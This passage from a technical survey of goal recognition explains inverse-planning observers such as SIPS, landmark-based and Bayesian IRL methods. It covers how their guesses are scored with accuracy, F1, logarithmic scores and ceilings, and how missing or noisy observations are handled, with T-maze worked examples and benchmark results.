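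The observer runs Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), an algorithm that keeps a set of hypotheses called particles. Each particle pairs a possible goal with a partial plan that an agent with that goal might have made. At the start, the observer draws the goals from the prior. When it sees a new state, it extends only the particles whose plans have run out, using the agent's own planning procedure. It then multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the observed state if that particle were correct, allowing for noise in the observation. The probability of a goal is the share of the total weight held by particles with that goal.

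After a while, a few particles may hold nearly all the weight. The observer then resamples, copying heavy particles and dropping light ones. It can also rejuvenate the particles by proposing goals close to the agent's current position, or by replanning from near the point where a particle's predicted path left the observed one. This can bring back a goal that the observer dropped too early.

SIPS reduces computation because the observer, like the agent, plans only as far ahead as it needs to. It also supports stronger conclusions from a few steps, since each action by an agent following a plan gives evidence about the whole plan.

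### Backtracking and failure

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues demonstrate the difference in a maze called Doors, Keys & Gems. The agent wants one of three gems, some of which are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one episode, the agent picks up a key, heads in a direction that suggests it wants the yellow gem, and then turns back for a second key, which it needs to reach the blue gem. SIPS switches to blue when the agent turns back. A Boltzmann-based observer still favours yellow, because it treats the return as a series of random errors.

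In another episode, the agent's goal is the blue gem, but it ignores two keys it will need and uses its only key on the first door, so it can no longer reach any gem. By the time the agent turns towards that door, SIPS has inferred that the goal is the blue gem. It can still infer this after the failure because a short search for the blue gem often ends in a dead end close to the gem. The Boltzmann observer infers that the goal is the red gem. An observer adapted from Ramírez and Geffner's method gives all three gems equal probability after the failure because it assumes that the agent can always still reach its goal.

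Eight people judged ten episodes of this kind, six of which involved detours or failures. Their average ratings correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and at 0.51 with those of the Boltzmann observer. With so few participants, this is only a pilot result.

### Accuracy across four domains

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used four domains for their main comparison: the gem maze, a taxi that carries a passenger across a grid, a block-stacking task with five possible words, and a hacker who attacks up to ten servers. The taxi domain has 125 states and the hacking domain about 10³⁰.

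The main baseline, Bayesian IRL, uses the product formula and assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational. It computes Q by value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value from those of its neighbours until the values settle. Three of the domains have too many states for this, so the program updates a random sample of states. A second version, the oracle, samples only states from the test episodes, which no real observer could do because it requires seeing the episodes in advance.

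The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each observer ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the path.

| Domain | Candidate goals | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67 | 92 | 86 |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 74 | 33 | 80 |
| Block Words | 5 | 91 | 56 | 96 |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | 87 | 5 | 100 |

SIPS clearly beats ordinary Bayesian IRL except in the taxi domain, the only one small enough for value iteration to work properly. In the gem maze and the hacking domain, Bayesian IRL performs exactly at chance because its values never converged. Those results come from a failed computation, so they are little evidence about the Boltzmann model itself. The oracle, which uses the same model with usable values, ranks the true goal first more often than SIPS does in all four domains at this point. A quarter of the way along the path, however,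 SIPS beats the oracle in every domain except hacking.

SIPS has a clearer advantage in speed. In the hacking domain, it took an average of 28 seconds per step, while ordinary Bayesian IRL took about 18 minutes.

The supplement to the paper also compares SIPS with the observer adapted from Ramírez and Geffner's method. On optimal paths, the adapted observer ranked the true goal first in every episode by the three-quarter point, in all four domains, while SIPS did so in 67 to 100 per cent of episodes. However, the adapted observer took up to 30 times as long. SIPS is therefore better when agents fail or the observer has to keep up with them, and a full planner is better when agents are competent and there is plenty of time.

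In most of these tests, SIPS used the same agent model that had produced the behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested it with wrong models, as with the misjudged reliability in the T-maze. In the gem maze, accuracy was 73 per cent with a matching model, 53 per cent when the real agent gave up its searches much sooner than in SIPS's model, and 80 per cent when the real agent was optimal. The goal of an agent that behaves better than the observer expects is often easier to infer, because its actions contain more information about that goal. On paths from five human volunteers, SIPS scored 79 per cent in the maze and 73 per cent on block words.

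### Goals written as programs

All of these observers choose from a short list of simple goals, such as reaching a place or building a word. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) describes goals more richly, as small programs that take a record of behaviour and return a score. These programs can combine conditions, require them in a certain order and reward partial success.

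*Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025) uses these programs to infer goals. Participants played a game in which they launched a ball among bins, conveyor belts, portals and other objects, and they invented goals for it. One participant gave 10 points for landing the ball in a basket and 2 for breaking a box. A language model drafted a program from each goal's description, and the researchers checked and corrected the drafts. The resulting dataset contains 394 goals, with recorded attempts by the people who invented them.

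A launch has only a strength and an angle, so the researchers could simulate all 36,000 combinations and score each one under every goal. They smoothed the scores so that near misses received some credit, then converted them into launch probabilities with a Boltzmann formula. As in the T-maze, the observer multiplied the probabilities of a participant's launches under each candidate goal and chose the goal with the highest product.

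In the test, the observer had to pick the right goal from a set of two to eight that people had created for the same level. It did better than chance for every set size and level, though Davidson and colleagues call it "far from perfect". One reason may be that the method assumes people are trying to score as highly as possible, while some may have wanted to show a range of outcomes. The goals are much more varied than destinations in a maze, but the observer still chooses from a list that includes the right one.

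### Inference without a list

In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024), 100 participants watched someone stack lettered blocks and typed in their guesses at the word being spelled, with no list to choose from. The word could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, so each of the 16 scenarios had between 145 and 807 possible words.

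The researchers' model, open-ended SIPS, generates its own candidates. After each action, it completes the letters already stacked into words, using statistics on which letters tend to follow one another. It then weights the words by inverse planning, as before, and drops the unlikely ones. If the agent puts I on top of N and K, for example, the model may propose "pink". If the agent then puts T on top of P, "pink" still fits the stacked letters but loses most of its weight, because someone spelling that word would have no reason to cover the P.

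Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared open-ended SIPS with a model that only completes words and one that weighs every possible word from the start. They measured how much each model's probabilities overlapped with people's guesses, on a scale from 0 to 1. Open-ended SIPS scored highest, at 0.35 with two particles. The model that weighs every word scored 0.31, and the completion-only model scored 0.30 to 0.32. Even the best model was well below the overlap of 0.44 between two halves of the human group.

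People and the small-sample model also failed in similar ways. When the word was "chump", most people didn't think of it until the last step, after considering "jump" and "hump". The two-particle model was equally late, while the model that weighed every word gave "chump" a substantial probability two steps earlier.

Open-ended SIPS was also the most accurate model. With its more thorough search method and 20 particles, it gave the true word an average probability of 0.204 and took about 2 seconds per action. Weighing every word with the same search method gave 0.186 and took 38 seconds, and completion alone gave 0.147. The approximation could be more accurate than weighing every word because that calculation is exact only for the assumed agent and word frequencies. The researchers had chosen the words and designed the scenarios by hand, and completing the visible letters probably happened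 to suit those scenarios better than the assumed frequencies did.

Letter statistics work only for spelling, so later systems use language models to propose goals. In one example from *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model generates 20 hypotheses about a colleague's taste in food, and inverse planning weighs them. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) describes a system that adds, removes and ranks possible goals during a conversation. The system in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) can also ask the person a question when the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the interruption.

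## Scoring an observer's guesses

While the agent climbs the stem of the T-maze, no observer can expect to be right more than half the time. Once the agent has turned and is far along the corridor, being right half the time is a poor score. To interpret a score, a reader needs to know how the designer counted correct answers and what the best and simplest observers would have scored on the same episodes.

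### What counts as a correct answer

Plain accuracy, also called top-1 accuracy, is the share of cases in which the observer's first choice is the true goal. Top-k accuracy is the share in which the true goal is among the first k choices. With the 24 destinations used by Doering and colleagues, blind guessing scores 4 per cent for top-1 and 21 per cent for top-5.

Many goal-recognition programs return a set of goals that tie for first place. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, count an answer as correct if the set contains the true goal, and they report the set's average size, called the spread, alongside the accuracy. *Leveraging Planning Landmarks for Hybrid Online Goal Recognition* (2023) counts an answer as correct only if the true goal is in first place alone. On the stem, an observer that returns both L and R scores 100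 per cent by the first rule and 0 by the second.

Precision divides the credit for a correct answer by the number of goals returned, which gives this observer 50 per cent. Papers calculate it differently. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* calculates it for each problem and averages the results, while *The More the Merrier* (2020) divides the overall accuracy by the overall spread. For GPT-OSS-20B with a tenth of the actions visible, the first calculation gives 28 per cent and the second gives 14. The landmark method scores higher on both, at 39 and 34 per cent, although its accuracy is much lower.

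The F1 score combines wrong inclusions and omissions:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of times the observer returned the true goal, FP the number of wrong goals it returned, and FN the number of times it left the true goal out. On the stem, returning both goals scores 2/3 and picking one at random scores 1/2 on average, so the observer does better by returning both. After one step on the corridor, it does better by returning only the likelier goal, which scores 0.8.

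Chance level also differs between F1 and accuracy. If both goals are equally common, an observer that always answers L has an accuracy of 50 per cent but an average F1 of 0.33 (0.67 for L and 0 for R). Elhadad and colleagues describe a baseline with an F1 of 0.3 to 0.5 in a two-goal test as effectively at chance.

Even the word "accuracy" is ambiguous. *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that Ramírez and Geffner's method had an accuracy of 0.78, a precision of 0.48 and an F-score of 0.65 in the Hanoi environment. The precision and F-score together imply that the method almost always returned the true goal, along with some wrong ones, so its accuracy would have been close to 100 per cent by Pereira and colleagues' definition. The 0.78 was probably calculated by treating each candidate goal as a separate yes-or-no decision.

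### Accuracy along the path

Researchers usually report accuracy for online inference at several fractions of the path. *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition* (2023) defines this accuracy as the share of episodes in which the observer is right after seeing a fraction λ of the observations.

Doering and colleagues plot accuracy at every tenth of the path, which shows a weakness that a single score would hide. Their main network roughly matches the approximate ceiling at the halfway point, but after the whole path it is right only 55.6 per cent of the time, against 93.1 per cent for the ceiling. The network averages over all the steps it has seen, so the last step, which lands on the destination, has little effect on its guess.

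The same fraction of two paths may contain different amounts of evidence. If a designer lengthens the arms of the T-maze, the same observer will be more accurate at the halfway point, because the stem is now a smaller part of the path.

Another measure is how long the observer takes to settle on the true goal. Suppose the goal is L, and the agent's first eight steps are up, up, up, left, right, left, left, left. A good observer favours L after step 4, is undecided again after step 5, and favours L from step 6 onward. It therefore converges at step 6, and it ranks L alone in first place after four of the eight steps. *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains* (2017) reports both convergence and the share of time the true goal ranks first.

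The average convergence point can mislead if it leaves out episodes in which the observer never converges. An observer that converges early in two easy episodes and never in the other eight would look better than one that converges slightly later in all ten. *A Generalized Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Player Goal Recognition*, a paper on video games, introduces a standardised convergence point to address this. If the goal can change during an episode, designers also need to measure detection delay and false alarms.

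### The best achievable score

In a simulation, the designer can compute the highest accuracy any observer could be expected to reach. An observer reaches this ceiling if it knows the true prior and the true agent model, applies Bayes' rule, and names the most probable goal. Its chance of being right is the probability it gives that goal, so the ceiling after t steps is the expected value of the highest posterior probability over all possible trajectories. The designer can calculate this by listing the trajectories in a small maze, or estimate it by simulating a few thousand episodes in a larger one.

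The table gives the ceiling on an observer's score in the T-maze when the goals are equally likely and reliability is the usual 0.8. It also gives the score of a crude rule that guesses at random while the agent is on the stem and afterwards picks the goal the last move pointed to.

| Corridor steps seen | Ceiling (%) | Last-move rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 80 |
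| 3 | 89.6 | 80 |
| 5 | 94.2 | 80 |

The second step does not raise the maximum accuracy an observer can reach, because it either supports the same guess as the first step or cancels the first step's evidence, leaving the observer with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

If a benchmark scores the observer after each of the first six steps, three on the stem and three on the corridor, the ceiling averages 66.6 per cent. A reader who saw "67 per cent" without the ceiling would think the observer mediocre, even though no observer could do better. The last-move rule averages 65 per cent, so these six steps barely separate perfect inference from a rule that uses only the latest step. To tell them apart, a benchmark has to score later steps.

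Doering and colleagues' ceiling is approximate because their reference observer estimates the agent's preferences from its past visits and uses a simplified model of its movement. A trained network could therefore score slightly higher.

### Floors

Chance is the lowest floor, and it is often too low to be informative. In the T-maze where L is the goal in 80 per cent of episodes, the floor is the 80 per cent an observer scores by always answering L. The ceiling is also 80 per cent until the second corridor step, when it rises to 89.6 per cent.

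Results from Shamir and colleagues show why a paper should report the accuracy expected from chance. In a maze with four rooms, two of their five recognisers are right 21.9 per cent of the time whether they see the first 30 per cent of the path or all of it. In a parking task, the same two score about 53 per cent, which looks respectable but also doesn't change with more evidence. The problems have between three and nine candidate goals, so chance accuracy could be anywhere from 11 to 33 per cent.

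The last-move rule can be extended to open spaces as a baseline that guesses the nearest goal in the direction of the last move. Doering and colleagues test for a similar shortcut. They pick episodes in which the agent passes within 50 metres of a place it rarely visits, cut the path off at the point closest to that place, and check whether the observer still ranks the true goal above it. Overall, their main network ranked the true goal higher more often than two simpler networks did, but not under every set of beliefs they gave the agents.

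Tests of language models need one more baseline, because *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* found that GPT-4o tends to favour the first goal on the list. A designer can shuffle the candidate goals and report the score from always choosing the first one.

### Confidence

Accuracy doesn't measure how sure the observer was. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to the true goal, averaged over episodes. A perfect score is 0, and lower scores are worse.

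The table shows five observers in the T-maze after the agent has taken one step in the corridor. One observer is undecided. The other four all name the goal that the agent stepped towards and are right 80 per cent of the time, differing only in the probability they give that goal.

| Probability given to the favoured goal | Accuracy (%) | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (undecided) | 50 | −0.693 |
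| 0.60 | 80 | −0.592 |
| 0.80 | 80 | −0.500 |
| 0.95 | 80 | −0.640 |
| 0.99 | 80 | −0.929 |

Under the logarithmic rule, the observer that gives the correct probability always scores best on average. The one that claims 99 per cent does worse than the one that claims to know nothing, because it loses 4.6 points in a fifth of the episodes. An observer that gives the true goal a probability of zero scores minus infinity. Designers can replace zeros with a small minimum, but they should choose it in advance because it sets the size of the penalty.

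An observer is calibrated if the goals it gives an 80 per cent probability are correct 80 per cent of the time. To check this, researchers group the answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The observer in the table whose confidence is always 95 per cent has a gap of 15 points between the two. Calibration alone is not enough, since an observer that always gives each goal 50 per cent in a balanced T-maze is perfectly calibrated but does not help identify the agent's goal.

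Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report the average probability given to the true goal, rather than its logarithm, alongside top-1 accuracy. In their hacking domain, which has 20 candidate goals, the oracle version of Bayesian IRL is far underconfident. After a quarter of the path, it ranks the true goal first in 94 per cent of episodes but gives it an average probability of only 0.09. SIPS ranks the true goal first in 65 per cent of episodes and gives it an average probability of 0.56.

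Scoring by the average probability assigned to the true goal favours overconfidence. After one corridor step in the T-maze, an observer who honestly reports 0.8 scores 0.68 on average, while one who claims certainty scores 0.80. At the three-quarter point in the hacking domain, SIPS has a top-1 accuracy of 87 per cent and an average probability of 0.87, as one would expect if it put nearly all its probability on one goal every time, including when that goal was wrong. A logarithmic score would penalise such confident errors heavily.

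Some observers don't produce probabilities. Elhadad and colleagues score each goal by how far the agent's actions differ from those a trained network would have taken. These scores are enough to rank the goals, and they leave calibrated scores to future work. The language models in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, however, had to give scores that sum to one. The paper reports that all of them were overconfident when they were given few actions, but this finding comes from reading their explanations, and the paper gives no calibration figures.

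### Agreement with people

Cognitive science studies often score an observer's guesses against people's judgements instead of the agent's hidden goal. The two scores conflict whenever the agent's behaviour is misleading. If an agent heading for L first steps right in the corridor, a sensible person will guess R. An observer that also guesses R matches the person but gets the goal wrong, while one that guesses L is right only by luck.

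Scores for accuracy and for matching people's guesses can also rank different models first. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, the model that best matched people's guesses at a word considered only two hypotheses at a time, while the most accurate one considered 20.

Correlation is the usual measure of agreement, but it can be high even when an observer favours the wrong goal. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' episode where the agent turns back for a second key, the Boltzmann observer kept favouring the wrong gem, yet its ratings correlated with people's at 0.80, compared with 0.99 for SIPS. Correlation also ignores scale, so an observer whose probabilities are all much closer to even than people's can still correlate perfectly with them.

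### How much evidence a test contains

Episodes that share a layout or an agent tend to succeed or fail together, so they contain less information than the same number of independent episodes. Doering and colleagues' main test has 480 episodes from 15 agents, about 32 each. If results from the same agent have a correlation of 0.1, the 480 episodes contain about as much information as 480 / (1 + 31 × 0.1), or about 117, independent ones. The standard error of a score near 35 per cent then rises from 2.2 to 4.4 percentage points.

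Averaging the results for each agent before testing for significance changed one conclusion about a network that predicts agents' goals. Researchers edited the network's input so that the agent appeared to believe its true goal was closed, and the predicted probability of that goal fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points. The p-value was 0.0001 when every episode was treated as independent, but 0.052 after averaging. The effect held up better on agents that were not in the training data, with a p-value of 0.0006 after averaging.

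Neural networks add another source of chance, because their answers vary with the random seed used in training. Doering and colleagues' main network has to predict the goal from explicit estimates of what the agent wants and believes. With three seeds, it beat a less constrained network in seven of eight comparisons on agents with unfamiliar false beliefs. With five seeds, on the ordinary test episodes, it lost by 19.6 to 25.3 per cent, and its scores varied more between seeds. These results don't contradict each other, because the tests differ, but three seeds are too few to establish a ranking.

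Elhadad and colleagues used ten seeds but only three test paths per goal in their grid. With two goals, one changed answer therefore moves accuracy by 17 points. In one comparison, the F1 scores were 0.83 and 0.80, each with a standard error of about 0.1, so the test does not show which method is better.

### New layouts and edited goals

An observer may name goals correctly because it has learned which movements go with which label in one maze. A stronger test is whether it can predict what the agent will do in a maze with a different layout. Suppose it has seen two steps to the left and gives L a probability of 16/17. The designer then moves L to the right-hand end and R to the left. The observer should now expect the agent's first corridor step to be to the right with probability 16/17 × 0.8 + 1/17 × 0.2, or about 0.76. An observer that has only learned that this agent goes left will predict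 a step to the left. Even an observer that knows the goal can be right only 80 per cent of the time, because the agent takes the wrong step a fifth of the time.

Elhadad and colleagues train and test in the same environment and leave transfer to future work. For language models, *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* proposes replacing the names of actions and objects with meaningless ones, without changing the problem's logic. Earlier studies found that language models planned far worse after this change.

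Doering and colleagues test the network on new agents, whose preferences differ from those in training, and find that it performs almost as well at the halfway point (36.1 per cent, against 36.3 for familiar agents). Halfway along a path, they also replace the network's estimate of what the agent wants, for instance changing "attend class" to "get food". This reliably moves the predicted probability towards places to eat, which shows that the network uses the estimate.

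To check the new prediction, researchers make the same kind of edit to the simulated agent, let the simulator draw a new goal, and compare the two. Across edits to wants and to beliefs, the network's first choice matched the simulator's goal in 6 to 22 per cent of cases, and its top five included that goal in 33 to 47 per cent, both above chance. These scores should also be compared with the best score possible on this test, because the simulator draws the new goal at random from the agent's preferences, and even an observer that knew those preferences exactly would often name a different one. When an observer returns a reward function instead of a label, researchers can also measure the distance between the inferred function and the true one.

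## Missing and noisy observations

The agent in the T-maze sometimes steps the wrong way, but so far the observer has seen every step correctly. Many benchmarks drop that assumption, and papers on them use the word "noise" for three different problems. Suppose the agent's goal is R. With a missing observation, the agent takes a step and the observer sees nothing. With a wrong observation, the agent steps right but the sensor reports a step to the left. With a mistaken action, the agent steps left and the sensor reports this correctly.

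Papers differ in which imperfections they include and how they classify them. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* allows missing actions but excludes sequences in which wrong actions replace real ones. Meneguzzi and colleagues build separate datasets for inefficient agents and faulty sensors. Shamir and colleagues add random noise to the agent's actions and states, and class the result as suboptimal behaviour. Pereira (2020), in *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models*, adds another source of error, an observer with an incomplete or inaccurate model of the environment. For example, a sensible detour looks like a mistake to an observer who doesn't know that a wall blocks part of the corridor.

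### The likelihood of what the observer saw

Mistaken actions need no new formula, because the agent model already gives them a probability. (The biased agents that Elhadad and colleagues built for GRAIL also belong here.) The probability of a trajectory τ under goal g, P(τ | g), is the product of the action probabilities along it. If observations may be missing or wrong, the observer doesn't know which trajectory the agent took, so it has to add up the possibilities:

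The probability of observations o given a goal g is P(o | g) = Σ P(τ | g) × P(o | τ), where the sum runs over all trajectories τ the agent could have taken.

The factor P(o | τ) describes the sensor. If the sensor misses some steps but makes no errors, this factor is 1 for every trajectory that agrees with what the observer saw and 0 for all others. If the sensor makes errors, the factor is the product of the probabilities of each report given what the agent did at that step.

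The rule for gaps assumes that they occur independently of the agent's behaviour. This assumption fails if a camera covers only the right arm of the T-maze, because an agent that disappears at the junction is probably in the left arm.

How much evidence is lost in a gap depends on what the observer sees afterwards. Suppose the observer sees only directions, and the agent's three corridor steps appear as "right", a gap and "right". The unseen step provides no evidence, so the odds for R are 16 to 1 instead of the 64 to 1 that three visible steps to the right would give. If the observer sees positions instead, and the agent reappears three cells to the right of the junction, the odds are 64 to 1 whatever happened in between.

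In a small maze, the observer can compute the sum without listing trajectories. For each goal, it stores the probability of every cell that the agent might occupy and updates these probabilities after each report. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) uses an approximation that needs less computation, for settings where most observations are missing. It compares the number of steps between two sightings with the change in distance to each goal, and adds up the wasted steps. Suppose the agent is seen at the junction and, five steps later, three cells to the right. It has wasted two steps if its goal is R and eight if its goal is L. With β again at 0.69, Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 formula turns this into odds of about 51 to 1 for R. The exact odds are 64 to 1.

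*WoRD* handles measured positions in continuous space, where the number of possible paths is infinite. It assumes each measurement is the true value plus a Gaussian error of known size, so a path becomes less likely as the squared distances between its points and the measurements grow. For each candidate goal, a network trained on recorded movements generates a path to that goal, steering it towards the measurements. *WoRD* then uses Bayes' rule to compare how well the paths fit the measurements.

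The paper argues that older observers become overconfident while a path is still ambiguous. A Kalman filter, which keeps one bell-shaped estimate of the agent's state for each goal, can settle on whichever goal the first noisy measurements favour. The paper also attributes classifiers' overconfidence to training that rewards them for putting all the probability on the labelled goal. This is true of any single training example, but the usual training loss is the logarithmic score, which is best on average when the probabilities are correct. A shortage of ambiguous examples may therefore be the more important cause.

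### A faulty sensor or an erratic agent?

Suppose the observer follows the T-maze through a sensor that reports the wrong direction 10 per cent of the time. If the goal is R, the sensor reports "right" when the agent steps right and the sensor is correct (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72), or when the agent steps left and the sensor is wrong (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02), so the probability of that report is 0.74. If the goal is L, the probability is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Each report of "right" therefore multiplies the odds for R by about 2.85, compared with 4 for a perfect sensor. After three such reports, the probability of R is about 0.958, compared with 0.985 for a perfect sensor. A fourth report raises it to 0.985.

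An observer that trusted the sensor completely would still assign a probability of 0.985 after three reports. It would expect to be wrong once in 65 such cases but would be wrong about once in 24.

A perfect sensor and an agent with reliability 0.74 would produce the same reports with the same probabilities. So would an agent that never makes mistakes and a sensor that is wrong 26 per cent of the time. If p is the agent's reliability, e the sensor's error rate and q the probability that a report points towards the goal, then

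2q − 1 = (2p − 1)(1 − 2e).

An observer can learn only q from reports of direction, however many it collects. That is enough to infer the goal from those reports. To predict where the agent is, the observer must also know how much of the error comes from the agent, because a mistaken step moves the agent but a misreport does not. After ten steps in a long corridor, an agent that never makes mistakes is ten cells from the junction. An agent with reliability 0.8 is six cells away on average, and one with reliability 0.74 is 4.8 cells away.

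A later position can therefore resolve uncertainty that remains after the individual reports. Suppose the reports are "right", "left" and "right", which give odds of 2.85 to 1 for R. If an accurate sighting then places the agent three cells to the right of the junction, the report of "left" was false and the odds rise to 64 to 1. If the agent is only one cell to the right, it took one of its three steps to the left, and the odds are 4 to 1.

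### Deleted and inserted actions

Designers of planning datasets start with a complete plan for the hidden goal, then create gaps by keeping a random share of its actions in their original order. Pereira and colleagues keep 10, 30, 50, 70 or 100 per cent of the actions in 15 planning domains. To add noise, they take four of those domains, keep 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the plan and add two random actions to each sequence.

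Inserted actions leave the real ones in place, whereas the T-maze sensor's misreports replace real steps with false ones. Random insertions are also unlikely to point consistently to one wrong goal, the way a badly calibrated sensor might.

Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 method requires a goal to explain every observation, so it can discard the true goal if the observations include a single action the agent never took, or if the agent makes one wrong step. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* avoids this by giving some likelihood to goals that explain the observations imperfectly.

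### Counting landmarks

Pereira and colleagues' method counts landmarks and does not require a plan that fits the observations. Landmarks, in their version, are facts that must be true at some point in every plan for a goal. To find them, a program works backwards from the goal. If every action that produces a necessary fact has the same precondition, that precondition is a candidate. The program then removes all the actions that produce the candidate and checks whether the goal is still reachable in a simplified problem where actions never undo anything. If the goal is unreachable, the candidate is a landmark.

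The observer ticks off the landmarks that appear in the preconditions and effects of the actions it sees. If it sees a landmark that must come after two others, it ticks off those two as well, which fills gaps in the observations.

In one example, an agent is stacking blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD, and the observer sees it lift E off A and put E on D. The agent has then achieved 6 of the 10 landmarks for RED, 5 of 10 for BED and 5 of 11 for SAD. Pereira and colleagues use such counts to compute two scores. The completion score averages the share of landmarks achieved for each part of the goal, which gives 0.67 for RED, 0.54 for BED and 0.58 for SAD. The uniqueness score gives less weight to landmarks that several goals share, and is 0.58 for RED, 0.42 for BED and 0.44 for SAD.

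The two actions don't distinguish the true goal, RED, from BED, because both words need E on D. RED scores highest because block R started clear and on the table. The score measures how near a goal is to completion, not how well it explains the agent's behaviour.

The completion score also never falls. If an agent in the T-maze steps right once and then left twice, it has visited one cell in each arm. If the arms are equally long, the landmark method gives L and R the same score, even though the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of L.

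### What the landmark method achieves

Pereira and colleagues prove that, with complete and correct observations, the true goal always gets the highest completion score in their landmark method, though other goals may tie with it. When observations are missing, accuracy depends on how many goals the observer may return. In the block domain, with 20 candidate goals and half the actions visible, the top-scoring goals included the true one in 65.1 per cent of problems. Returning every goal within 0.2 of the top score raised this to 98.7 per cent, but the method then returned 6.1 goals on average. A fast version of Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 method reached 97.9 per cent with an average of 2.6 goals, but took 2.5 seconds per problem, compared with 0.2 seconds for the landmark method.

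The next table shows results with two inserted actions. In the landmark columns, the observer uses the uniqueness score and returns only the top-scoring goals. The "Chance" column gives the approximate accuracy of an observer that returns the same number of goals at random.

| Domain (candidate goals) | Plan kept (%) | Landmark accuracy (%) | Goals returned | Chance (%) | Ramírez and Geffner 2010 (%) |
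|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus activities (2) | 25 | 82.1 | 1.13 | 57 | 88.3 |
| Campus activities (2) | 100 | 72.1 | 1.00 | 50 | 99.2 |
| Network intrusion (16.6) | 25 | 30.0 | 1.11 | 7 | 35.5 |
| Network intrusion (16.6) | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 6 | 100 |
| Grid with keys (8.3) | 25 | 53.3 | 1.72 | 21 | 8.8 |
| Grid with keys (8.3) | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 12 | 10.0 |
| Kitchen (3) | 25 | 88.8 | 2.55 | 85 | 53.3 |
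| Kitchen (3) | 100 | 66.6 | 1.13 | 38 | 73.3 |

In the grid with keys, the landmark method benefits from not having to explain every action. On complete plans with no false actions inserted, the answers from Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method included the true goal in 93.4 per cent of problems. With two false actions inserted, that method did no better than chance, while the landmark method was always right. In the campus domain, however, the 2010 method was clearly better.

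In the kitchen domain, the landmark method's accuracy is 88.8 per cent when 25 per cent of the plan is observed and 66.6 per cent when the plan is complete, but the second result is better. At 25 per cent, the average sequence contains 2.5 actions, two of which are false, and the method returns nearly all the candidate goals, so its accuracy is barely better than chance.

### Discarding some of the observations

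Meneguzzi and colleagues give the observer an estimate of the sensor's error rate, ε. For each goal, their linear program estimates the cost of the lowest-cost plan that matches the observations, but it may ignore a share ε of them. In one example, two goals each cost 3 to reach, and the observer sees eight actions, one of them false. If a plan must match all eight, the estimated costs are 13 for the true goal and 11 for the other, so the method picks the wrong goal. With ε = 0.2, the program may ignore one action, the estimates fall to 7 for the true goal and 9 for the other, and the method picks the true goal.

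This rule is cruder than the sum over trajectories. In the T-maze, explaining a report as a sensor error makes that report nine times less likely, whereas here the program can ignore observations without penalty, but only up to the limit.

To test the method, Meneguzzi and colleagues built 8,288 problems from optimal and suboptimal plans, with and without insertions. Inserted actions numbered a fifth of the real ones, rounded up. They scored each answer by its overlap with the set of goals that fit the real observations at least as well as the true goal does. With half the actions visible, the average overlap was 0.78 for optimal plans, 0.76 for suboptimal plans and 0.68 for optimal plans with insertions. False observations reduced the overlap more than suboptimal plans did, even though the program had the correct error rate.

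The program can ignore up to a fifth of the observations, rounded down, so the method is weakest when it has the least evidence. If a sequence has three real actions and one false one, the limit rounds down to zero and the program cannot ignore the false action. In the optimal dataset with 10 per cent of the actions visible, sequences average between one and three real actions in every domain.

### gr-libs and gr-envs

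Shamir and colleagues' benchmark consists of two open-source packages. gr-libs contains recognition programs and test problems, and gr-envs contains the simulated environments:

- two grids, one 13 by 13 with walls and the other 9 by 9 with lava, where an episode lasts about 10 steps;
- two mazes for a rolling ball, one with four rooms and one with a central obstacle, at about 80 steps;
- a car park where the car starts at a random point and has to stop in the right space facing the right way, at about 15 steps;
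- a robot arm that reaches for a point, at about 20 steps.

In *GRAML*, Shamir and Mirsky (2025) call the task online dynamic goal recognition. The observer first learns the environment, then receives a set of candidate goals, and then sees behaviour to explain. The task is "dynamic" because a new set of candidates may later replace the old one. Their example is a robot that recognises which dish a person is making and has to adapt when someone adds a recipe to the book. Their definition assumes that the agent pursues only one goal, so the benchmark does not test whether an observer notices the agent changing its goal within an episode.

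Each problem has three to nine candidate goals, five on average, and each serves in turn as the true goal. Each goal is tested at four levels of observability (30, 50, 70 and 100 per cent), with both consecutive and scattered samples. A problem with five goals therefore has 40 cases, and the five problems in each environment have 200 in total. At 100 per cent, the consecutive and scattered versions are the same test.

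Consecutive samples from the start of a path test whether an observer can recognise a goal early. Scattered samples test whether it can cope with gaps, and are usually much easier because they can include steps near the goal. If each arm of the T-maze is seven cells long, the shortest route to either goal has ten steps. The first three steps, or 30 per cent, are along the stem and give no evidence about the goal. Three steps chosen at random all fall on the stem only once in 120 times. In an example run on the parking task, a recogniser named the right goal in 33 per cent of cases from the first 30 per cent of the path and in all cases from a scattered 30 per cent.

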